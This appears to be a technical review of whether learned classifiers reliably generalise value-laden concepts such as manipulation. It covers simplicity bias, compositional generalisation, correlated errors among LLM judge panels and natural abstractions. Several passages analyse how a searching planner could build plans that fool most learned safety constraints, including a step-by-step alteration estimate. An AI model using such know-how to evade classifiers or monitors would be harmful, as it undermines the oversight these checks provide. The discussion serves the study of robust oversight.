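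Part of neural networks' bias toward simple functions comes from how they represent functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that random parameter settings are far more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones, with probability falling roughly exponentially as complexity rises. This resembles a 2^(−length) prior in which the network determines the language used to measure length. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes work that traces the bias to ReLU, a common network component, and finds that the bias suits image classification but not tabular data. A network can therefore have a strong bias toward simplicity that is wrong for its task.

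Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predicted when a network will abandon a simple feature. In their theory, the learner chooses the model p with the lowest value of

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the model's length, N the number of training examples, and D(p) the average number of extra bits needed to encode a label because p predicts imperfectly. Suppose again that the physical-force rule takes 120 bits and the intended concept 300. If the shorter rule wastes 0.01 bits per example, the intended concept becomes cheaper after 18,000 examples. If it wastes nothing, because the data contain no manipulation, no number of examples is enough.

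They tested this on images of handwritten digits, which the networks had to classify as below or above five. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In another version, each image also carried one of many watermarks, which predicted the label well but took many examples to learn. The networks then relied on shape until they had enough data to switch to watermarks. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

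The watermark result matters for value-laden concepts because more data made the networks less reliable. If reviewers share habits and blind spots, a network trained on enough of their labels could learn those too. The intended concept would then be the best choice only for intermediate amounts of data. The test used simple images with easily separated features, and Marty and colleagues expect a more gradual switch where features overlap.

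*Singular learning theory*, a mathematical account of models in which many parameter settings produce the same outputs, offers another way to measure complexity. It uses the volume of parameter settings near a trained network's own that fit almost as well. As the tolerated extra loss ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the *local learning coefficient*. A lower λ means that the parameters can be specified less precisely, which takes fewer bits. To leading order, each unit of λ adds log₂ n bits for n examples, or about 20 bits for a million.

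*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) connects λ to the length of a two-part code for neural networks and compares it with practical compression methods. Engineers could estimate λ for two networks of the same architecture, one that has learned the physical-force rule and one that has learned the intended concept. This would help show which is simpler for that architecture, but λ alone does not show which rule a given network has learned.

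### Testing whether "forcing" is simple for a learner

Marty and colleagues measured a concept's length by how quickly the learner acquires it. They trained a model on a few examples, measured its loss on the next block of examples, added that block to the training data, and repeated. The length is the loss in excess of the final loss, summed over all examples. If the excess averages 0.5 bits per example for the first 100 examples, 0.2 for the next 200, 0.05 for the next 400, and zero after that, the concept's length is about 50 + 40 + 20 = 110 bits.

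The same method could test the simplicity assumption for a value-laden concept:

1. Collect plans in which physical force, threats, deceit and tone vary independently, and have people label them after careful discussion.
2. Measure the length of the intended concept for the chosen learner, including whatever it has absorbed from earlier training.
3. Relabel the plans according to rival rules, such as "physical force or threats" and "a hurried reviewer would object", and measure those lengths too.
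4. Train the learner on ordinary plans where all these rules agree. Then test it on kinds of manipulation that were absent from training, including plans that a planner found by searching for mistakes.

If the intended concept is the shortest and the learner classifies the new kinds correctly, both assumptions gain support. If a rival is shorter, the first assumption is false for this learner, and if the intended concept is the shortest but the learner still follows a rival, the second is false. The labels must come from people who know about the deceit in each plan, because otherwise step 2 would measure the length of the human simulator's rule. The experiment also compares only rules that somebody has thought of, and there could be as many as 2^110 rules no longer than a 110-bit concept.

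## Assuming the concept is built from known parts

People can recognise a new kind of lie because they already have concepts such as belief, intention and harm, and can combine them. Taylor's *probabilistic programs*, one of the candidates from the 2015 exchange, similarly combine simpler concepts from a library. They allow for uncertainty about each concept and eventually refer to what the system senses. Taylor thought this view implied more about a learner than statistical learning theory does, but she had no good formal model of the difference.

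The assumption is that the intended concept combines parts the learner already has, by a rule that stays the same in new cases.

### Manipulation as a small program

If the library contains "believes", "intends" and "is in someone's interest", a program for manipulation might check whether a plan gives someone a false belief, whether the planner knows the belief is false and intends it to make the person do something, and whether that action is against the person's interest.

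For the messages to the lonely man, the program might assign a 90 per cent probability that the sender knows the messages misrepresent the man's friends, 95 per cent that the sender wants them to get him to sign, and 90 per cent that signing is against his interest. If these judgements are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 77 per cent. Otherwise, the program also has to model how they depend on each other.

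No part of this program is specific to text, so it treats a letter, a phone call and a forged video alike. Ten ways of reaching someone, ten kinds of false belief and ten kinds of loss make 1,000 combinations. A learner that treats each combination separately needs labels for all of them, while one that has the program only needs to recognise the 30 parts.

However, the physical-force rule is also a program built from simple parts. The assumption therefore helps only when the data include some manipulation, such as lies told face to face, and we want to know whether the learner will extend the concept to lies told by text.

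### Learning a character from one example

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) is a well-known demonstration of this approach. Its method, *Bayesian program learning*, treats a handwritten character as a program for drawing it. The program builds strokes from a library of short pen movements and specifies where each stroke attaches to earlier ones. Running it again with slight variations produces another example of the same character.

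The system learned its library from drawings in 30 alphabets. It then saw one image of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find the same character among 20 images drawn by another person. It looked for programs that could plausibly have drawn both images. It was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 13.5 per cent for a deep convolutional network, which was then the standard method for images.

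The new characters used much the same pen movements as the old ones, and the designers had built into the system the assumption that characters consist of strokes. Nobody has a comparable account of what parts make up manipulation.

### What the training data must cover

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a theorem about when knowledge of the parts is enough. They consider processes of the form

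f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where z_k describes the k-th part, φ_k gives that part's contribution, and C combines the contributions. A model that matches f perfectly on the training distribution also matches it on new combinations if four conditions hold:

1. The model combines its parts with the same C as the true process.
2. Every value of every part that occurs in use also occurs somewhere in training.
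3. The training cases vary enough to reveal each part's full contribution.
4. The functions are sufficiently smooth, and the model's parts agree with the true ones for at least one training case.

A small example shows why the first condition matters. Suppose people score plans by how much pressure they involve, and a score of 10 or more counts as forcing. An honest message to a man with many friends scores 1, a misleading message to him scores 4, and an honest message to a lonely man scores 3. If the effects of deceit and loneliness add, deceit adds 3 and loneliness adds 2, so a misleading message to a lonely man scores 6. If they multiply, deceit multiplies the score by 4 and loneliness by 3, so the same message scores 12. Both rules fit the three known scores, but the new plan counts as forcing only under the second.

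The third condition fails when one part hides another. In Wiedemer and colleagues' example, a shape in the foreground of an image always covers the same piece of the shape behind it, so the model never learns what that piece looks like. Similarly, if every deceitful plan in training also contains a threat, the model can't learn anything about deceit from the label "forcing".

The researchers tested the theorem on computer-generated images of two overlapping shapes. In training, one shape could vary while the other stayed at or near a standard form. A network with the correct combination rule built in explained 95 per cent of the variation across all combinations. An ordinary network did about as well on familiar combinations, but across all combinations it did worse than always guessing the average image. When the researchers left a gap in the positions that one shape took in training, the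 model with the built-in rule failed exactly in that gap. In another test, a model succeeded even though the third condition was not met, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The theorem assumes that the learner receives the correct description of every part. For manipulation, this would include what the sender believes and what is good for the recipient. The theorem also assumes that C is known, which Wiedemer and colleagues consider approximately true for objects in a scene but not for language.

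### When known parts meet for the first time

*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives more detailed conditions than earlier work, for processes with several layers. The training data determine the result for a new combination if each part receives inputs within the range it received in some training combination. This training combination can be different for each part.

Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, gives a test of whether the data determine how two relations combine. The model places each entity at a point and represents each relation as a displacement r, the same wherever the relation occurs. Suppose the training facts say that x leads from a to b, y from b to c, and z from a to c. Then

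a + r_x = b, b + r_y = c, and a + r_z = c.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives r_x + r_y = r_z, so for every entity, one z step equals an x step followed by a y step. If the z facts only involve entities unconnected to any x-then-y path, the positions do not cancel, and the facts do not determine the rule. In general, the facts determine the rule if and only if it can be derived by adding and subtracting multiples of their equations.

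Rydel trained small linear networks in 200 artificial worlds where the z facts were unconnected in this way. Adding a single linking fact raised accuracy on withheld combinations to between 77 and 100 per cent, depending on the network's depth. Networks that kept training on the original facts stayed between 3 and 11 per cent. For this simple model, people can therefore check before deployment whether a combination is settled. A well-chosen example can also raise accuracy more than any amount of further training on the old ones. But the check requires knowing that relations combine by addition.

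Language models can have a similar problem. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) argues that familiar skills can fail when a new problem makes them interact in a new way. After withholding some skills from training, the researchers could restore performance on deeper problems only by adding examples that combined skills, not by adding examples of isolated skills. By analogy, teaching a model about belief and about people's interests separately may not be enough to teach it about manipulation.

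### Networks without built-in parts

Ordinary networks sometimes learn the parts on their own. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained standard networks on artificial tasks that each combined a few modules from a larger set. With 16 modules and up to three per task, sufficiently large networks explained 95 to 100 per cent of the variation on withheld combinations, for all six ways of describing the task to the network. The researchers also proved that the network size needed to approximate all the tasks grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of combinations grows far faster.

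A network still generally failed if a module was missing from training. Redhardt and colleagues also required that no group of modules appear only with one another. Training data in which deceit always concerns money and threats always concern housing would violate this requirement.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that training on more varied combinations of image attributes, such as colour and shape, improved performance on unfamiliar combinations, while adding more images of familiar combinations did not. The paper also proved that if a network represents an image as a sum of one vector for each attribute, seeing each attribute value in two combinations is enough to generalize to the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would let the network generalize to the other 80.

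*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves a partial converse for yes-or-no attributes that a linear classifier reads from the network. For these attributes, reliable and stable performance on all combinations requires this sum structure, with different attributes changing the representation in perpendicular directions. In existing vision models, such sums explained about 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Models that fit this structure more closely did better on unseen combinations. Engineers could measure the fit before deployment and treat a poor one as a warning sign.

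According to the 2026 paper, a list of attributes does not record which attribute belongs to which object. Whether a plan is manipulative depends on this kind of information. A plan could be deceit if the sender knows the truth and the man does not, but not if the man knows the truth and the sender is mistaken, even though both versions contain the same parts.

### Does extrapolation require the exact rule?

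Rocha, Dutra and colleagues make a much stronger claim in their preprint *Exactness at Inference* (September 2026). They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes with a representation *structurally equivalent* to the process that generated the data. This means that the representation's parts and operations correspond to those of the process and preserve their relations for every permitted input. For example, a formula for x² meets this condition, but a standard network that has learned x² between −3 and 3 does not. Above x = 3, the network roughly follows the line 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36.

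They also claim that only a model with an exact hypothesis can identify which distant queries have answers determined by its training data. Their evidence is a single constructed task, the function sin(x² + y²). The 1,200 training points lie between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the queries lie between 2.2 and 4 units away. If u = x² + y², the training points cover values of u from 1 to 4.84. The sine function repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, so a query at u = 8 has the same answer as a training point at u = 1.72. In this sense, the training data determine the answers to 56.3 per cent of the queries.

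A program that searched through formulas found the right one and answered these queries almost perfectly. Six neural networks had an error of 4.43, even though the function's values stay between −1 and 1. Their disagreement was only about a quarter of their error, so it understated how wrong they were. The settled queries were also farther from the training data on average than the others, so uncertainty scores based on distance tended to flag the settled queries instead of the unsettled ones.

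This example shows that, given the right assumptions, an answer can follow from the training data even for a case far from that data. Engineers who abstain on every unfamiliar case may therefore abstain unnecessarily. The example does not show how often this happens, or that extrapolation always requires an exact rule.

Whether a query counts as settled also depends heavily on those assumptions. The training points cover only 61 per cent of one cycle, so the function never repeats within the data. The repetition comes from the sine operator, which the researchers had included in the search. Someone who trusts the whole recovered formula can answer every query, but none of the distant ones can be answered from the data alone. The figure of 56.3 per cent applies to someone who trusts the repetition but not the rest of the formula.

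When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine operator, the search returned a wrong formula without warning. The formula still beat its closest rival by more than twice the margin their method requires. They point out that its poor fit to the training data would reveal the problem, but a poor fit is easier to notice in a task without noise than in one where reviewers disagree about the labels.

Redhardt and colleagues' results also count against the general claim, because their networks handled new combinations well with only approximate solutions. But the numerical inputs stayed within the training range, so the results do not contradict Rocha and colleagues' point about extending curves beyond that range. A classifier also doesn't need an exact score. If the true pressure score is 12 and the threshold is 10, any estimate above 10 gives the right label.

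Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is not a theorem. They would consider it refuted if, for example, a fitted approximation agreed exactly with a process it cannot represent exactly, even on cases chosen by an adversary. Such a result is nearly impossible by definition. Requiring exact agreement is more reasonable when a planner searches over plans, because the planner can look for ones where a small error in the score changes the label.

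Their most useful point for manipulation may be that an output is unreliable wherever a fitted component used to compute it is unreliable. For example, engineers could write an exact logical rule for manipulation but use a neural network to judge whether the sender knows a message is false. The rule would then fail on any new kind of message where the network fails.

### Does "manipulation" come apart?

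Some value-laden concepts seem to have parts. In common-law courts, someone who sues for fraud typically has to prove a false statement, knowledge that it was false, an intention that somebody rely on it, actual reliance, and loss. Judges can apply this list to frauds that use technology unknown when the list took shape.

But the small program for manipulation makes mistakes in both directions. It flags a poker bluff, because the player gives an opponent a false belief, knowingly and on purpose, and the opponent loses money by folding. Most people would not object to the bluff, because the players agreed to a game that allows it. The program also misses a case in which someone pressures a grieving widow into a bad sale using only true statements, timed for when she is most upset. The engineers could add prior agreement and emotional vulnerability to the program, but they don't know how many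 more additions it will need.

Parts can also change with context. Accepting a low price may be against a seller's interest when the buyer is a stranger but not when the buyer is her son. Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem requires each part's contribution to be a fixed function of its own input, and "interest" doesn't meet that requirement if it depends on the relationship. The engineers can treat interest and relationship as one larger part, but then training has to cover their combinations. If 20 yes-or-no considerations all had to be merged this way, there would be more than a million combinations, and if each needed its own label, knowing the parts would not reduce the number of labels required.

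*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) reviews systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Such systems have solved longer sums and larger puzzles than those they were trained on, where the rules stay the same. The review calls for research on how much the benefits depend on the encoded knowledge being valid in the new setting. For manipulation, the main uncertainty is whether that knowledge would be valid.

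### Testing with withheld combinations

Engineers can investigate this assumption by leaving some combinations of parts out of the training data while keeping every part in it. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a simple example. A system learns from the commands "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", and then has to carry out "jump twice and turn left".

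For the concept of forcing, the engineers could describe each plan by its channel, any threat or deceit, the recipient's vulnerability, the likely loss, and any prior agreement. The training data would include deceit in person and honest text messages, but no deceit by text message. People would discuss the withheld plans carefully before classifying them.

The engineers could first fit a simple rule to the correct descriptions of the training plans. If no such rule predicts people's verdicts on the withheld combinations, the list of parts is incomplete or the concept depends on context in a more complicated way. If one does, they can test the learner on the plans themselves, using both the withheld combinations and new examples of familiar ones. If the learner is much less accurate on the withheld combinations, it has not acquired the rule. They could then add one linking example, as in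 Rydel's experiment, and see whether it also corrects the learner on other combinations.

A planner may still find errors in a learner that tests well. If the learner makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen combinations, the engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that it is wrong on fewer than one in 1,000. But 20 yes-or-no parts give about a million combinations, so about 1,000 could still be wrong, and a planner could find them. The test also does not cover manipulation that uses a part nobody listed.

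## Assuming many weak constraints rarely fail together

A concept built from a few known parts can fail because of one bad part, such as a neural network that incorrectly predicts whether a sender knows a message is false. In 2015, Loosemore proposed making concepts depend on thousands of loose associations, so that no single mistake would matter much.

### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore contrasts two ways of building a mind. A logical system holds explicit goal statements, such as "maximise human happiness", and derives plans from them. A *swarm relaxation* system has many simple elements that keep adjusting their states to satisfy as many *weak constraints* as possible. A weak constraint is a preference about how elements fit together that other constraints can outweigh. For example, when someone reads smudged handwriting, the letter shapes, the neighbouring letters and the sense of the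 sentence each favour some readings, and the reader settles on the one that fits best overall.

His case for trusting such a system has four steps:

1. The system's motives consist of weak constraints, just as its concepts do, so no single statement about happiness controls what it does.
2. A disastrous plan violates a great many constraints at once. Forcing everyone onto a dopamine drip might fit the words "make people happy", but it conflicts with almost everything else the system knows about what people want, including the fact that they are screaming.
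3. The constraints are small and largely independent, so it is very unlikely that most of them fail together.
4. The system's reliability is therefore statistical. Individual gas molecules move erratically, yet the pressure of the gas is steady because their movements average out.

Loosemore accepted that nobody could prove a system of many weak constraints safe. He thought the same was true of its rivals, because a full specification of "friendly" would be about as large as the system it was supposed to check, and would have bugs of its own. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he admits that nobody has built a general AI this way, but he counts people as about seven billion natural examples. People are mixed evidence, since a good confidence trickster can get past all of a victim's suspicions at once.

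The second step is plausible for the dopamine drip but much less plausible for the messages to the lonely man, who signs willingly and may even thank the sender. The links Loosemore saw between manipulation, deception and harm help only if the system recognises the deception.

Taylor restated the argument to check her understanding: the concept goes wrong only if many constraints go wrong together, and some kind of independence makes this unlikely. She had little confidence that the errors were not strongly correlated. Loosemore agreed that this was where they differed.

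### How much depends on independence

Suppose a majority vote of 101 constraints decides whether a plan forces someone, and each constraint is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability of about 10^−24. Even if each constraint is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, the majority is wrong only about once in 80,000 cases. The argument is attractive because it gets a very reliable concept from unreliable constraints.

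Now suppose that 1 per cent of novel cases have some feature that makes every constraint wrong, while each constraint is still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall. Checking the constraints one by one would not reveal the difference. But the majority is now wrong in at least 1 per cent of cases, however many constraints of the same kind are added.

The correlation between the errors of any two constraints in this example is only about 0.09. A common way to express the effect of a correlation ρ among n voters is the *effective number* of independent voters,

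n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which compares how much their average error rate fluctuates with how much it would fluctuate for independent voters. Here it is about 10, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, or 11, however many constraints the designers add. But even 10 is too reassuring. Ten or so independent voters, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, would produce a wrong majority far less often than once in a hundred cases.

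### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers had relied on a similar assumption in *N-version programming*, where several people write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. They hoped that different programmers would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

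Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited numerical precision.

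Voting would still have helped much. By Knight and Leveson's counts, two or more of three randomly picked programs would have failed together on about 37 cases in a million. A single program failed on about 700 in a million on average, and if failures had been independent, the figure for three programs would have been about one. A vote among all 27 programs would have been right every time, because no more than eight failed on any one case. The results here support a weaker version of Loosemore's claim, that many imperfect judges can be much better than one. However, the test cases were random draws of a familiar kind, and nobody was searching for inputs that would make most of the programs fail.

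Knight and Leveson also cautioned that they had studied only one fairly small application. They suggested that the shared faults may arise because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or because testing removes the mistakes that only one person makes and leaves the common misconceptions. The second explanation would apply to machine learning too, since training corrects the errors that show up in the data.

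### Language models fail on the same cases

*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes a revival of such experiments now that language models can easily write extra versions of a program. These models are also the most convenient systems for measuring how learned errors coincide.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to multiple-choice questions in two collections, one from 71 models and one from 349. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in the first collection and 42 per cent in the second. Picking wrong answers at random would give 33 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after allowing for these similarities. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar internal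 representations may partly explain this.

If two models are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a plan is forcing, they must give the same answer, so it matters how often they are wrong about the same plans. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for models that judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

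The results for 300 pairs from a data set of safety preferences are closer to the concepts at issue here:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier models | 68% | 0.41 | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

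A vote among the three strongest models did slightly worse than their average, though with 300 pairs a gap this small could be due to chance. "Error" here means disagreement with the human label. When three capable models all disagree with the label, the label may be wrong, and for a value-laden concept it can be hard to tell whether it is.

Other measurements are similar or worse. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so no panel of such models of any size could be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often went against it.

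Loosemore's constraints would all be inside one system, where the correlation may be even higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from different small models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and thirty from the same model were typically equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.3. The estimates from one model scattered independently around a wrong value.

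### The cases that defeat every model

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no method of choosing among models' answers can have an accuracy above 1 − β, where β is the rate at which all the models are wrong. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on so few problems. An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found that all 37 of its models got the same 160 questions wrong out of more than 12,000, or about 1.3 per cent.

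Chen also proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine β. In the earlier example, the errors of the 101 constraints had a correlation of 0.09, and all 101 failed together in 1 per cent of cases. The same correlation and individual error rates can arise if plans merely vary smoothly in difficulty. In one such model, all 101 fail together in only about 2 of every 10^13 cases.

Checking that many weak constraints rarely fail together requires looking for joint failures directly, which is slow when they are rare. To be 95 per cent confident that a common cause affects fewer than one novel case in a million, a tester would need about three million representative novel cases without a joint failure, and nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of situations that no one has thought of. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software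 Reliability* reaches a similar conclusion about software on which lives depend. It argues that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is so high, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

### Why novel cases are the worst place to assume independence

Constraints learned from the same data lack the same information. If no training plan involved manipulation by text, training has not corrected any of the 101 constraints on such plans, and whatever makes one classify the messages as harmless is likely to affect the others.

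The constraints also share an objective. If training rewards every constraint for predicting what reviewers say, then a message that misleads reviewers makes all the constraints fail. Deception is an especially effective common cause of failure because so much of the evidence about consent depends on what the victim believes. Once the man believes the lie, he agrees, sounds cheerful, makes no complaint and recommends the sender to others. One lie therefore defeats the constraints that check these four things, even though they seem to be separate checks.

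Relaxation can make matters worse. The elements adjust to one another, which corrects a lone error, but if enough of them start with the same error, the rest may adjust to fit it. Similarly, atoms in a magnet tend to line up with their neighbours, so large numbers of them can end up pointing the same way. Because the elements influence one another, their final agreement is not evidence from many independent sources.

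Search can produce a plan that fools most of the constraints even if their errors are independent on random plans. With a 10^−24 chance per plan, a planner that draws plans at random will effectively never find one that fools the majority. But it could start with a manipulative plan that about ten constraints already misclassify, and alter it bit by bit. Suppose each alteration affects a single constraint and has a 10 per cent chance of fooling it. Fooling the 41 more constraints needed for a majority would then take about 410 alterations. Real plans may not divide up so neatly, but the calculation shows that a tiny failure rate on random plans is weak evidence that a failure is hard to construct.

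### What deliberate diversity has achieved

Superficial differences between judges do little to make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found no consistent benefit from varying the model family or the prompt. Two copies of a model that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second copy raised the effective number of judges by just 0.11. Fine-tuning six judges with reinforcement learning lowered their average correlation only from 0.17 to 0.15.

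Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. Adding the five open models to the six frontier models roughly doubled the effective number on general preferences, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 per cent. The accuracy lost by adding worse judges can outweigh the benefit of greater independence. Morwani and colleagues' method addresses the cause more directly by training each new model on features the earlier ones ignored, but they tested it against random noise and not on new kinds of case.

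Designers can also change the voting rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes how to use the measured pattern of errors among 28 language models to set the number of votes required, allowing for cases where wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. Suppose deceit makes 80 of the 101 constraints approve every deceitful plan, while the other 21 still object 90 per cent of the time. A majority vote then approves all of these plans. If 16 objections are enough to block a plan, the system stops about 98 per cent of them and blocks only about 4 per cent of harmless plans. This works only if deceit leaves some constraints working and the designers have seen enough deceit to choose the number 16.

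Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers don't leave diversity to chance, but work out what could make all the components fail together and change the design to remove it. The equivalent for "forcing" would be constraints that rely on different facts, rather than differently trained judges of the same message. One could depend on what the man says, another on what the sender knows, and a third on what the man's friends say they really think of him. A lie that convinces the man does not change his friends' answer. A planner might mislead the friends as well, but it would then have to deceive several people who can compare what they were told.

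## Assuming different learners arrive at the same concepts

Similar learners share mistakes, as the language models did, but they might also share the right concept. If every capable system that studies people learns roughly the human concept of manipulation, engineers would not have to teach a system how to classify each new kind of case. They would still have to find the concept inside the system and connect it to the system's decisions. Taylor thought much of her disagreement with Loosemore was about whether learners converge like this.

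In a post from about the same time, the researcher Kaj Sotala suggested that for a given task and kind of data there may be one best way to organise the data, which people and machines would reach by different routes. His main evidence was *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a network learns for words while doing a simple task such as telling valid sentences from invalid ones. The difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", although nobody trained the network to make it so. Sotala acknowledged that the networks learned from human sentences, so they could hardly avoid picking up human categories. He also pointed out that convergence with people assumes that the same organisation is best for brain cells and for digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it.

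### Three claims in one hypothesis

The best-developed version of this idea is the *natural abstraction hypothesis* of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most details of a system and keeps what is useful for prediction. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review and critique of Wentworth's work by Chan, Lang and Jenner, gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction but not the movement of each hair, because noise obscures the effects of the hairs before they reach the mouse. Many other creatures with different goals would need the same summary.

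Applied to "manipulation", the hypothesis combines three claims:

1. The world favours certain concepts, because a few compact summaries carry most of the information that is useful for prediction.
2. Learners of very different kinds find these concepts and use them.
3. Human values are expressed in them, so that "manipulation" is one of these concepts or is easy to define from them.

Even if the structure of the world leads every competent physicist to the concept of temperature, "manipulation" may not be that kind of concept. Chan and colleagues note that if human values were natural abstractions, even very simple ways of aligning an AI might work. If only ordinary concepts such as "tree" and "message" are natural, people could understand a system's internal representations more easily, but somebody would still have to define manipulation in terms of those ordinary concepts.

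### A theorem about translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's concepts contain its own. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, or *latent*, which we can call A for Alice and B for Bob. The theorem uses three conditions:

- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
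- *Mediation*: given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent accounts for everything that connects them.
- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to work out the latent, so A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is temperature. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Temperature also mediates, because someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about one chunk from the molecules in the other. Chaotic collisions have destroyed almost all other information the chunks shared.

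The central result is that any mediator determines anything redundant. If B mediates and A is redundant, then for any fixed value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But both results equal A, so they always match. If A were "hot" with probability p and "cold" otherwise, two independent results would match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is below 1 unless p is 0 or 1. So p must be 0 or 1, which means that B determines whether the gas is hot.

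So if Alice's latent is natural, she can compute it from any mediator Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if Alice's latent mediates and she can compute it from any mediator Bob might use, it must be natural. Bob's latent could simply be X₁, which is a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

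The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two sets of 1,000 and records whether each set has more heads or more tails. The two sets nearly always have the same majority, unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who knows only the second set has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has on average at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits. This is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no guess that is wrong about one time in 60.

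Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity takes the same value in both observations and the observations are independent given that quantity. Even when one exists, the theorem does not prove that learners will use it, though Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that they often will. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it suits a system that can pass along only limited information. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits a system that cannot rely on any single input.

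### Is manipulation like temperature?

In the example of the messages to the lonely man, let the latent be "this plan is manipulative", X₁ the text of the messages, and X₂ the man's later behaviour. Mediation fails because, even among plans known to be manipulative, he is more likely to avoid his sister and sell his flat if the messages mention them. A mediator would have to specify who lied about whom, and for what purpose.

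Redundancy alone is enough for Alice to recover a concept from Bob's mediator, so this failure matters less than it seems. But redundancy is also hard to satisfy for manipulation. The same words can be an honest report or a lie, depending on what the friends really think, so the text does not show whether the man was manipulated. His behaviour does not show it either, since he is cheerful and signs willingly. Including the sender's private notes in X₁ and what the friends say in X₂ helps a little, because each may then show that the messages were false. But the friends cannot tell whether the sender lied or was mistaken.

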